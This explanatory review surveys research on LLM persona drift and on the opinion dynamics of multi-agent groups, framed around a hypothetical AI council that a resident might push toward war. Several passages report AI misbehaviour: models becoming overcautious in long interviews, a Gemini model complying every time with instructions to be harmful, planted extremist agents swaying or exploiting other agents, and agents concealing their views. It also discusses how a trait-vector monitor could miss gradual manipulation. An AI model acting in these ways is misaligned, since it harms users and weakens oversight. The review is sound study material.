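Unlike the Assistant Axis, which can't distinguish an angel from a demon, a persona vector measures a single trait. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced the method in 2025. To make a vector for altruism, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) had the small model Qwen 2.5 7B answer the same questions in altruistic and non-altruistic ways. Another model rated the answers, and the study kept only the pairs with a clear contrast. The vector is the model's average internal activity for the altruistic answers minus the average for the non-altruistic ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains that developers can use such a vector to monitor a trait or to steer the model's activations toward or away from it.

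The method works only if prompts that ask for a trait shift the model's activity in a consistent direction. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) relies on this consistency to follow a conversation turn by turn. The researchers scored six behaviours, including toxicity and empathy, from the model's activity at the end of each user message, before it replied. To check the scores, they wrote system prompts that told a model to show a trait and tested how well the scores matched those instructions.

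An operator with an open model could make a belligerence vector in the same way and check it before each vote. This would probably detect a character openly prompted to be warlike. A resident's gradual nudges would be harder to detect, because they might change the model's activity less than an ordinary change of subject does. A low score wouldn't guarantee a peaceful vote, since a model can approve a blockade in a calm, procedural tone.

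### Do assigned characters last?

Lu and colleagues began their long conversations with the default assistant, but the system prompts for council characters move the model away from that default before the conversation starts. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to assigned characters over more than 100 rounds. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000.

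The personas weakened, and the models' answers became more like those of the same models without a persona. The typical wording that distinguished the two groups of answers decreased by about 41%. Personas weakened faster when users wanted help with tasks than when users interviewed them about themselves, and they weakened less in larger models.

Fading also made the characters safer. At first, the models were more willing to answer dangerous requests in character than without a persona, but this difference shrank as the conversations went on. One Gemma model playing Lestat described how to hurt someone before any conversation, but refused after 102 rounds of interview. The models also became overcautious in the interviews, and another character eventually refused to help stage a massacre for a television show.

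In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) tested whether an unpleasant persona lasts through a long conversation. They told three models either to be sarcastic and annoying while still giving sound advice, or to be cold and machine-like. Each model answered 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, covering entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. Another model rated the replies on seven-point scales, and the researchers calculated how far each persona was from the same model's default behaviour.

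| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

With a sarcastic persona, DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini moved about 60% of the way back to the default, while Gemini moved only 4%. The cold persona became warmer in all three models. The sarcastic persona faded more than twice as much in finance, medicine and mental health as in entertainment. If models treat military questions as similarly serious, an abrasive council member might soften most when the subject is war, but nobody has tested this.

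In a separate test, Reani and colleagues told the models to be deliberately harmful and sent each one the same message about mental health 100 times. GPT-4o mini refused or overrode the instruction every time, DeepSeek's service blocked every attempt, and Gemini complied every time. Gemini was also the model that kept its sarcasm, though a single message is limited evidence.

These results seem to conflict with many-shot steering, because a model that has given dozens of sarcastic replies has dozens of examples to copy. The software dropped older messages as the conversations grew, so fewer examples may have remained than there were turns. A more important reason may be that the users' messages were scripted and stayed the same whatever the model said, so nobody rewarded the sarcasm or returned it. ChatGPT became more hostile when Tantucci and Culpeper fed it the turns of real quarrels, and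 Li and colleagues found that chatbots pick up their partner's instruction. Together, these findings suggest that a harsh persona is more likely to last if the people it talks to are harsh too.

A model that slips partly out of character may not become milder. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had models play 800 characters in fictional scenes. The average score for staying in character fell from 3.21 for moral heroes to 2.62 for villains. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) likewise finds that training models to behave well makes them worse at playing immoral characters than moral ones. But the models in *Too Good to be Bad* often failed by replacing scheming with open aggression. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 turned a subtle contest between two manipulators into a shouting match with physical threats. A model that played Sun Tzu without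 his skill at strategy could therefore sound more warlike than the real Sun Tzu, who might have advised the council to avoid a battle.

### When models talk to each other

On a council, most of what a character reads during a debate would come from other models. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one model assigned to each side. An attractor state is a pattern that conversations tend to settle into whatever the topic. To find these states, they converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style and subtracted the topic's average.

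When two copies of the same model debated, they usually ended in a region typical of that model. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, often began commenting on the conversation itself.

When two different models debated, each usually moved toward where its partner ended up when debating itself. On a scale from 0 (the model finishes at its own usual end point) to 1 (it finishes at its partner's), GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. The scale measures how similar the replies were, so a model could pick up its partner's style and still disagree.

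The researchers also asked the models for their positions after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward neutral whichever side they were assigned. Grok 4.1 remained strongly supportive throughout, and GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. When copies of the same model talked without assigned sides, the level of support they settled at depended on the model, but they didn't consistently become more extreme.

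Drift from the default persona can also lead to peaceful behavior. Ko and Geiping recount Anthropic's 2025 report of a "spiritual bliss" state in Claude Opus 4. In more than 90% of conversations between copies of the model, the copies moved from discussing philosophy to expressing mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols. A council of agents in that state wouldn't invade anyone, but it might also neglect practical work.

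### Which way would the council drift?

The characters seem more likely to drift back to a mild default when the council does practical work, its members stay civil and its model doesn't sustain harsh personas. Meetings could easily be long enough for this to happen. If each of the 17 characters spoke six times, the record would contain 102 speeches, and for any one character, 96 of them would be someone else's.

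A move toward aggression seems more likely when proposals ask the characters to speak about their identity and destiny, when residents or other members are hostile, and when the model keeps an abrasive persona, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Under those conditions, how the character is written also matters, because a model that fully becomes Gandhi has drifted from its assistant persona without moving toward war.

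These are guesses about direction, based on conversations with simulated users or prewritten messages. The internal measurements come from open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and none of the experiments ended in a decision about using force. Drift also varies among the newest models. In an extension from September 2026, Ding and colleagues found more drift in Claude Opus 5 than in the other models they added, and almost none in GPT-6.

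Even drift back to the default assistant persona could help a resident who wants conquest. In the averaging model, a Gandhi agent whose position never changed kept a persistent voice from completely winning over the others. If Gandhi drifts into a polite assistant, the council loses that opponent, and the assistant may be quite willing to help draft a schedule for patrolling a reef that belongs to someone else.

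## Simulated groups of AI agents: do they grow more extreme when they deliberate?

The opinions of AI agents in a group usually move closer together when the agents talk. Some groups settle near the middle, some end up together at one extreme, and others stay split into two opposed camps, even when no agent was told to hold its position. The outcome depends heavily on which language model runs the agents.

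### The same characters on different models

In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss government subsidies for electric vehicles. Each agent had a one-sentence persona. One was a climate scientist convinced that rapid subsidies were a moral necessity, and another headed a taxpayers' union and opposed large public spending on principle. In each of 20 rounds, every agent read the statements from the round before, wrote a new one and filled in the same questionnaire.

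The questionnaire has six items, three for subsidies and three against, which the agent rates from 1 to 7. The ratings give a score between −1 (against) and +1 (for). If all six count equally, an agent that gives every favourable item a 6 and every unfavourable one a 2 scores +0.67. An agent that agrees equally with every item scores 0, so a habit of agreeing doesn't count as an opinion. As a control, the same agents filled in the questionnaire 20 times without reading or writing any statements.

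In one test, five agents were strongly for subsidies and five strongly against. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side with all five models tested. With discussion, 40% of Claude Opus 5 agents left their side. Half of those switched sides, and the rest apparently ended exactly in the middle. About 10% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents and 3% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents left their side, but no GPT-4.1 or Gemini 3.7 Flash agents did.

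The GPT-4.1 agents that supported subsidies became more extreme, with their average score rising from +0.67 to +0.91. Discussion may not have caused this shift, because the gap between GPT-4.1's two camps was probably even wider in the control, where the scores were more spread out. Answering the same questions repeatedly may have made the agents more extreme, and discussion may have slightly reduced that effect.

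The table shows the standard deviation of the ten final scores. It also covers a second set of less committed personas whose views were spread evenly between the two sides. Their scores started with a standard deviation of 0.47.

| Model | Less committed, alone | Less committed, discussion | Committed, alone | Committed, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
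| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | – | – |

Claude Opus 5's less committed agents ended up with very similar views both after discussion and alone, so without the control, readers could easily overestimate the effect of discussion. Each figure comes from only three to five runs, but the models ranked in nearly the same order when the researchers changed the topic to a four-day working week.

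The same sentence therefore produced a firm character on one model and an easily swayed one on another. If Sensay moved its council to a different model, Gandhi's opposition to war could become much weaker or stronger even if his description stayed the same. A model that produces firmer characters would also make Sun Tzu harder to talk out of an attack.

A model that holds firm on its own views may not do so when it plays a persona. In Huang and Zhang's experiment, Claude Opus 5 was the only model whose moral judgements didn't change under either kind of pushback, but its personas gave way the most in these discussions. An operator who chose it because it resists pressure might get a council whose personas soon stop disagreeing.

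### Which opinion models fit

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also fitted several mathematical models of opinion to the discussions among the less committed personas:

- For GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the best fit was the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which members average what they hear but stay anchored to their starting views.
- For Gemini 3.7 Flash, it was usually a model in which everyone drifts toward the same point, apparently about −0.29, or mildly against subsidies.
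- For Claude Sonnet 5, it was a model with a pull toward the extremes.
- For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the leading models fitted about equally well.

The three that fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model differ mainly in one weight, which is 0.92 for GPT-4.1, 0.70 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.60 for Claude Opus 5. This appears to be the weight an agent gives its own latest view when averaging it with its colleagues' views.

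The fits vary in quality. Given only the starting views, the fitted model predicted the Claude Opus 5 agents' scores with a typical error of 0.13, compared with 0.35 for assuming that no agent would change its view. For GPT-4.1, the errors were 0.20 and 0.26, so the fitted model improved the predictions much less. The type of model that fitted the agents could also change with the topic. On the four-day week, the Friedkin–Johnsen model fitted Claude Sonnet 5, and the model with a pull toward the extremes fitted Gemini.

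A good fit also doesn't prove that the agents influenced each other. Claude Opus 5's less committed agents converged just as much when alone, so the anchored averaging may partly describe a drift toward the model's default position. A resident would find that drift hard to control, but the company that chooses the model could change its direction.

### Does the whole group move outward?

The spread of views can't show whether a group polarized in the psychologists' sense. If all 17 council members moved from mild to strong support for expansion, the spread would stay at zero.

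Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents*, used two measures to distinguish a more extreme group from a divided one. They measured the members' average distance from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 2, and how evenly the members split between the two sides, from 0 to 1. Six agents who all strongly support a proposal score 2 and 0. If three strongly support it and three strongly oppose it, they score 2 and 1. Some papers would call both groups polarized.

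*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for group polarization, using a simulation based on Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment with French students. Four agents started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, an average of +1.5. They discussed a question until they agreed, and then each gave its own rating. If they had behaved like the students, the average should have risen.

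It moved by an average of −0.09 across 24 configurations, each combining one of three models with a particular wording of the instructions. The shift varied widely between configurations, with a standard deviation of 0.56, so the average is indistinguishable from no shift. In 21 of the 24, the final average was between 1 and 2, which suggests the agents mostly compromised.

The researchers then added one sentence to every agent's persona to see what would change the outcome. Telling the agents that they would rather not hold the group up lowered the shift by a further 0.23 points, the only clear effect. Telling them that they found new arguments easier to agree with raised it by 0.19, but the result was too variable to rule out chance. Encouraging them to say what they really thought made the discussions about two and a half times as long but barely changed the ratings.

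The discussions were very short. Without an added sentence, the four agents took an average of 2.5 speaking turns in total, so at least one agent usually said nothing. The agents had little chance to pool arguments, which is probably the main way human groups polarize. But the longer discussions didn't produce polarization either. Agents running on the same model may have had few new arguments to offer each other.

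*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) found that some groups do become more extreme. Each group of 25 agents spent ten rounds discussing abortion, climate policy, immigration or the direction of a country's politics. Twelve agents started on each side and one started neutral. The agents ran on one of three older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In a control, the same agents wrote ten rounds of replies, but each saw only its own earlier text.

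The agents' average distance from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 1, started at 0.70, then rose to 0.78 in the groups and fell to 0.60 among the solo agents. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still had an opinion ended on the same side. In 21 of those, all 25 agents ended at the same extreme.

The groups started evenly balanced, so this isn't quite group polarization, which amplifies an existing lean. Averaging can't explain it either, because a balanced group would average out near the middle. It may be a snowball effect. If one side happens to argue a little better in the second round, a few agents switch, and in the third round everyone reads more text from that side. Fadel and colleagues didn't test the mechanism.

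The effect may be smaller than it appears. A separate language model labelled the agents' opinions from their text, and when its label differed from a human reader's, it was usually more extreme. More than half the agents were also instructed to favour information that supported their beliefs. But both apply equally to the solo agents, which became more moderate, so they don't easily explain the difference.

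A council split evenly between war and peace might therefore not reach a compromise. If the snowball explanation is right, a resident who moved a divided council slightly toward one side could lead all its members to take that side.

### Groups that decide questions of foreign policy

Zhu and colleagues tested agents on foreign policy, which is closer than subsidies or abortion to the question of whether to attack a neighbour. They used the three tasks from Kertzer's experiments, in which human groups were about as biased as individuals. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, the model in Sensay's worked example, and their personas were based on the human participants' survey answers. Groups of equals and groups with a leader and advisers each discussed all three tasks, giving six comparisons with people.

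Changing the wording of a task moved the agents' decisions in the same direction as people's in five of the six comparisons. Four matched on a stricter test that also accounts for statistical significance. In one of the mismatches, which involved groups of equals, people read more hostile intent into a military incident when it caused deaths, but the GPT-4o agents showed no clear effect.

The discussions suggest a possible reason. In one, five agents considered a fatal sinking. They focused on the phrase "without further information" in their instructions and talked mostly about gathering intelligence and avoiding escalation. At the end, one declined to answer, and most of the others judged hostile intent unlikely or somewhat unlikely. That caution would help a council facing an ambiguous incident at sea, but it seems to have depended on a few words in the prompt.

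Agents seldom reversed a position once they had stated it. In a discussion of the epidemic problem, four agents favoured the plan that would certainly save 200 people. The fifth, whose persona was comfortable with risk and supported "militant internationalism", argued for the gamble round after round. All five held the same positions at the end as at the start. Leaders also tended to keep their first opinion whatever their advisers told them.

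The researchers selected these transcripts, so we can't tell from them how often agents change their minds. In the five-round forum simulations by Lin and colleagues, GPT-4o agents moved toward the majority at 19% of their opportunities, the highest rate of any model in the study. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini did so at 3%.

How much GPT-4o groups disagreed after discussion also depended on the task, with more disagreement than in human groups on the epidemic problem and less on the other two tasks. When groups of equals judged a proposal that might have come from an adversary, the variance of answers was 0.013 for GPT-4o and 0.042 for people. These figures cover only the groups in which every agent gave a usable answer, a little over half of those eligible.

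Like Kertzer's experiments, this study doesn't show whether the groups were more warlike than their members. But if GPT-4o characters rarely change their minds in discussion, their personas and the text they read beforehand largely determine the vote. Describing the epidemic in terms of deaths made the GPT-4o groups take more risks, as it does with people. A resident might sway the vote more by describing a disputed reef as territory the island is about to lose than by trying to win the debate.

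### Why some groups agree and others split

When two agents debate, they often end up saying similar things. In *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025), two agents running on the small model Llama 3.2 3B debated 362 controversial topics, one as an analyst who relied on evidence and the other as an ethicist who focused on values. The similarity between their final statements averaged 0.88 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven, where 1 means identical in meaning.

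This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems because, as with Ko and Geiping's scale, similar texts can take opposite sides. A debate about film critics, given as an example of agreement breaking down, still ended with a score of 0.77.

When Reza told both agents to be contrarian and ran them on the larger gpt-oss-20B, many debates ended with scores between 0.3 and 0.7. Because both the model and the personas changed, it's unclear which caused this result. Adding a moderator told to build consensus raised the scores of these contrarian pairs. Sensay's "consensus protocol" could have a similar effect.

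*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which agents tended to converge. Cau and colleagues, who ran the experiment, attributed this to agents accepting and rejecting others' views unevenly, not to sycophancy. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) reports that chats between Llama 3.1 8B agents became more positive in tone as groups grew beyond five members. Agents in a positive conversation could still vote for an aggressive goal, but they are less likely to quarrel with each other.

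Camps form more often when agents choose whom to talk to. In 2024, *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* reported that agents could move to extreme positions if they mostly heard from others who shared their views. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) found that agents in social networks connect with similar agents and influence each other.

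*Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these simulations. Thousands of ChatGPT agents discussed party politics, gun control or an abortion ban, and each could contact agents it already knew or new ones. At the start, 40% were neutral. By the end, 22.5% were neutral about the parties, 5.1% about abortion and 0.4% about gun control. Most of the others had split into left-leaning and right-leaning camps and increasingly talked to their own side.

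The left-leaning camp was larger, apparently because of the model's own opinions. Right-leaning agents, but not left-leaning ones, sometimes switched sides even after talking to an agent that agreed with them. When Piao and colleagues made agents check that their messages matched their assigned opinions, the two camps remained but became about equal in size. Some of the decline in neutral agents could still have come from repeated questioning, which pushed GPT-4.1's agents toward more extreme opinions even without any discussion.

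These camps seem to conflict with the convergence that Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found, but several of their tests help reconcile the two findings. In one test, agents named the other agents they took seriously and then heard only from them. GPT-4.1 agents mostly chose like-minded agents, and their final spread was 0.44 instead of 0.34. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agents showed no such preference and still converged.

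In another test, all the agents started neutral, with personas that favoured neither side. After 30 rounds their views had barely spread out with any model, even when the agents could choose whom to hear. Choosing partners therefore seems to preserve a division that already exists. The simulation by Piao and colleagues started with such a division, since 60% of its agents leaned left or right.

Group labels made the most difference. The researchers labeled agents by their starting views, told them what each group thought, and gave an agent's own group more weight. With GPT-4.1, the final spread rose from 0.34 to 0.58, while the other models' agents stayed about as far apart as they had started or moved closer together. But 0.58 is slightly below the 0.60 that GPT-4.1's agents reached without discussion, so the labels may mainly have stopped discussion from bringing the agents together.

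Group size also matters. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction could strengthen the models' individual biases, create new ones or reverse individual preferences. These effects didn't grow in proportion to the number of agents, so a council of 17 might behave differently from both the groups of ten and the groups of 25.

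Under Sensay's plan, all the characters debate the same proposals, and nothing published suggests that they will have parties or choose whom they listen to. They are therefore more likely to converge than to split into lasting camps, especially if they run on a model whose personas give in easily. Parties or private circles of advisers could make camps more likely. A resident would find it harder to win over all of a divided council, but might need to persuade only the larger camp.

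## Simulated groups with a few agents that never give way

A resident may be able to sway a group without the support of the larger side if a few members who agree with the resident never change position. To test this, researchers add agents to a group and tell them to hold one position whatever the others say. An early example is Project Sid, a 2024 simulation in Minecraft, in which a few influencer agents swayed how other agents voted on changes to a constitution.

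Planted agents speak in every round as members of the group, while residents send in proposals from outside. A planted agent is closer to a council member that a resident has completely won over, or to a conqueror that residents have voted onto the council.

### One extremist or ten

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, connected 104 agents in a network where each had about six neighbours. In most runs, five were extremists, placed at random. In the election scenario, the extremists fanatically supported an outsider candidate. Their system prompt fixed their answers to six questions at either 1 or 7 on a seven-point scale, and included instructions to be loud and emotional and to recruit others.

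The other 99 agents had ordinary personas, such as an unemployed 33-year-old woman who cares a great deal about fairness. The extremists' message spread through the network, and an agent that received it could pass it on to its neighbours. After each round, the ordinary agents rated the same six questions and wrote a diary entry, which the software added to their context in the next round. A run ended when the ratings almost stopped changing, or after five rounds.

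The table shows how many points the average rating moved toward the extremists' answers.

| Model | All agents | Ordinary agents only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.89 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 2.86 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.78 | 2.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

These are big changes on a scale whose ends are six points apart. With GPT-5.5, the agents' average willingness to share an unverified claim of election fraud rose from 1.8 to 4.9.

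Claude's agents ended with a smaller shift toward the extremists, but after one round they had moved 2.5 points, almost as far as the agents on the other models. Their shift then fell to 1.1 points after the second round and 0.9 by the fifth. The agents on the other three models had stopped moving by the second round. A council running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 might therefore vote quite differently after one round of debate than after five.

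The most surprising result comes from a financial crisis scenario run on DeepSeek, in which the extremists urged everyone to withdraw their savings and sell their investments. The ordinary agents moved 2.79 points with one extremist, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten. Taken at face value, this means a single council member could move the other 16 about as far as several could.

### Would the group have moved anyway?

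Chen and colleagues measured movement against a single survey taken before any interaction. In the opinion scenarios, they didn't run the same rounds without extremists, which they list as a limitation. Some of the movement could therefore have come from the diaries, the repeated questions or the ordinary agents' influence on each other. Agents in the electric vehicle experiment changed their scores a good deal when they only answered the same questionnaire repeatedly. The four models in the election scenario also appear to have shared one set of starting ratings, so any initial differences between the models' answers would count as movement.

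The lack of a control run with no extremists matters more because groups with one extremist and groups with ten moved by nearly the same amount. The same pattern would appear if the extremists had done very little. For example, if a group with no extremists had moved 2.7 points, the single extremist would have added about 0.1.

There are two more favourable explanations. First, the message passed from agent to agent, so one source could have reached the whole network within a few steps. Second, the agents' ratings in the financial scenario started at an average of 3.6 on a scale that ends at 7, so they could rise by at most 3.4 points. With a single extremist, they already rose by more than 80% of that, which left little room for nine others to add anything.

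The specific opinions that changed in the other scenarios suggest that the extremists did have an effect there. In one about an epidemic, the average willingness to be vaccinated fell from 5.3 to about 2.3, and trust in experts fell too. It's hard to see why ordinary agents would turn against vaccines and doctors if nobody argued against them. In the election scenario, the agents became keener to tear down the political establishment but less willing to support electoral reform, an odd combination that exactly matches the extremists' prompt.

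Panic in a financial crisis is easier to explain, since agents who read about mortgage defaults and hidden bank losses might decide to withdraw their money without any encouragement. Chen and colleagues varied the number of extremists only in this scenario, so the claim that one extremist is as effective as ten rests on the case where the control was most needed.

A different experiment, which used the prisoner's dilemma, did include a control. In this game, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get three points each, and if both defect, they get one each. If only one defects, it gets five and the other gets nothing. Each agent played its neighbours for five rounds, and the extremists were instructed to exploit any agent that trusted them.

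Cooperation fell from 95.4% without extremists to 83.0% with them for GPT-5.5, and from 77.9% to 65.4% for GLM-4.7. These rates include the choices of the extremists and of agents that retaliated against them. With five extremists, about one game in ten includes an extremist. If both sides had defected in all of those games and nothing else had changed, cooperation would have been about 86% for GPT-5.5 and 70% for GLM-4.7. The remaining drop of three to five percentage points would have to come from ordinary agents defecting against each other.

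With a proper control, the extremists' behaviour still seems to spread to other agents, but much less than the shifts in opinion suggest. Some agents were slow to stop cooperating. One cooperated in three of its five games against an extremist that defected every time, and only then concluded that its attempts to build trust had failed.

### Stubborn agents that mostly prevented agreement

Dhayalkar (2026) found a much weaker effect in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*. Each agent estimated the probability that a claim was true, for example that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. In each round, it heard one neighbour's estimate and updated its own. Dhayalkar measured how eight small open models responded to different combinations of the two estimates, then used those measurements in place of the models to simulate 10,000 agents over 30 rounds. Up to 10% of the agents always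 put the probability at 95%.

Raising the share of stubborn agents from zero to 10% moved the final average by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.9 of a point on the seven-point scale that Chen and colleagues used. The main effect was on how often runs ended in agreement, which fell from 91% to 17% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 100% to zero for Llama 3.1 8B.

Part of that fall may come from how agreement was measured. A run counted as agreement if the standard deviation of the estimates was below 0.12. If that calculation included the stubborn agents, a run with 10% of agents at 0.95 and everyone else at exactly 0.5 would have a standard deviation of 0.135. It would fail the test even though all the ordinary agents agreed.

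The two studies conflict less than they seem to from their headline numbers, because Dhayalkar compared runs that had stubborn agents with runs that had none. This choice of baseline matters a great deal for models that drift on their own. With neutral wording, groups running on the smallest Qwen model ended near 0.95 whether they started at 0.3 or 0.7. A group that started at 0.3 therefore moved about 0.65, or 3.9 points on a seven-point scale, and the stubborn agents can account for at most 0.9 of those points. A comparison with the starting survey would have attributed all 3.9 points to them.

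The stubborn agents could also only state a number, while the extremists in the other study made emotional appeals. Each agent heard from one random neighbour per round, so even when 10% of agents were stubborn, it heard from a stubborn one only about three times in 30 rounds. When two agents disagreed by at least 30 percentage points, the listener moved away from its neighbour's estimate in 5% to 24% of cases, depending on the model, though some of this was probably the model's own drift.

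Wording often mattered more than stubbornness. When Dhayalkar kept the numbers the same but had agents state their estimates in a confident, hesitant or wordy style, the final average varied by 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues is closer than Dhayalkar's to a council that debates in speeches and runs on a large recent model. But of the two, only Dhayalkar's comparison isolates what the stubborn agents add. Until someone makes that comparison in a setting like Chen's, the effect of one council member who never gives way could be anywhere from slight to very large.

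### How many agents it takes to overturn a name

The naming game avoids some of this difficulty because the group starts in full agreement on one name. The researchers then look for the critical share, the smallest committed minority that makes the rest switch. It was about 25% in the experiment on people by Centola and colleagues.

The range is far wider for AI agents. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran the game with language models in 2025. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the critical shares in that work ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model.

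Passaro and colleagues then simulated groups of 10,000 agents, using response patterns that earlier work had extracted from four older models. The agents chose between two words, such as "tall" and "short". Groups that start without a convention usually settle on the same word of the pair, so the researchers measured separately how large a minority it took to overturn the preferred word and the other word. The table gives the median of this critical share, in percent, for groups in which any agent can meet any other.

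| Model | To overturn the preferred word | To overturn the other word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7 | 0.2 |
| Phi-4 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5 | 23.0 |

The medians leave out a few Llama cases in which the group abandoned its word without any committed agents at all.

When agents prefer one option to another, the size of the committed group needed to switch the population can depend heavily on the direction of the change. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of emotion words. With a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek's output, a committed group of 3% could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. They also found that a committed group sometimes needs fewer members if it moves the population to an intermediate word first.

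If policies work similarly, the number of members needed to push a council toward conquest depends on which policy the model's agents tend to settle on. If they tend to settle on peace, it might take a majority to move the council to conquest, while one or two members could return a warlike council to peace. The naming game can't confirm this because its words have no moral weight.

The percentages also don't convert neatly into seats on a council of 17. Flint and colleagues found that in small groups the critical share can vary a lot between runs, because a few chance meetings can decide the outcome. In larger groups the critical share settles at a value that may be higher or lower than in medium-sized groups.

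The committed agents' position in the network also matters. Passaro and colleagues tested a network where a few agents had many connections and most had few. The median critical share was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they held the least-connected positions. In a council where everyone hears everyone, no member is better connected than the others. But if a program combines the members' views into one text, whoever influences that program has a position similar to that of a well-connected agent.

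Good connections don't help a minority much if its agents are willing to give way. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026), 36 agents chose between red and blue. They earned money only if they all chose the same colour, and slightly more if it was the one they preferred. The five best-connected agents preferred red and the other 31 preferred blue. Six open models reached agreement in 26 of 180 games, always on blue. In comparable experiments with people, a well-connected minority often got its way. The five agents had no instruction to stick to red, and they could earn more by giving in than by holding out.

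An agent's influence also depends on the model it runs on. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed a large, a medium and a small model from the same family in groups of 24. Each model started with its own meaningless label. In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often. In groups with 12 agents on a larger Claude model and 12 on a smaller one, the larger model's label won 81% of the time. If Sensay ran Churchill on a stronger model than Gandhi, Churchill might have more influence in debates even before any resident talked to either of them.

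Models also differ in how much peer disagreement it takes to change their answers. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told agents what share of their peers had given the opposite answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% disagreed, while GPT-4o mini could change its answer when only a minority disagreed. Both models are now old, but the newer experiments show the same kind of variation.

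### Agreeing in public and disagreeing in private

A committed minority could also get its way if its opponents keep quiet. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested this with groups of 20 agents discussing a rule, such as an order to return to the office five days a week. The system prompt gave 16 agents reasons to oppose the rule and gave the other four agents reasons to support it. It also told the opponents that others seemed to favour the rule, and asked them to share their thoughts while fitting in.

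The agents could state their assigned views when YS asked them privately before the discussion. During the discussion, 64% to 94% of the opponents did not voice opposition, depending on which of eight models they ran on, with GPT-4o at 87%. Removing both the remark about other people's support and the request to fit in lowered the range to 52% to 92% and GPT-4o's figure to 66%.

A keyword count scored each statement, and neutral statements counted as conforming, which is a loose definition of conformity. But human readers who checked 100 of the GPT-4o mini discussions found more conformity than the keyword count did, so the scoring probably doesn't exaggerate the result. Conformity was lowest on political topics, where it still averaged 78%.

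After the discussions, GPT-4o agents estimated on average that 49% of the group opposed the rule, when the true figure was 80%. The opponents' views came from a prompt. This makes the experiment more relevant to the council, because Gandhi's opposition to war also comes from a prompt, though one could object that an agent with an assigned view has nothing real to hide. If the first few speakers on the council favour taking a reef, the characters whose descriptions oppose it might answer vaguely, and every later speaker would then read a record of apparent agreement.

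YS then inserted a message from a dissenter, who admitted to serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them. YS counted the message as a success if open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points. That happened in 48% of the discussions with GPT-4o, in 26% with Qwen3 235B, and in 15% or fewer with the other six models. It never happened with Kimi K2.7.

The dissenter usually failed even though 80% of the group privately agreed with it. This is somewhat reassuring if the council's established position is peaceful, because a lone voice for war would start with much less hidden support. If the apparent consensus is already for war, a lone Gandhi arguing for peace would have the same trouble. When the dissenter mentioned having spoken privately to several people who shared its concerns, the success rate rose to 64% for GPT-4o and from 9% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B. Citing an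 anonymous poll in which 80% opposed the rule was less effective for both models, and for GPT-4o it was less effective than mentioning no support.

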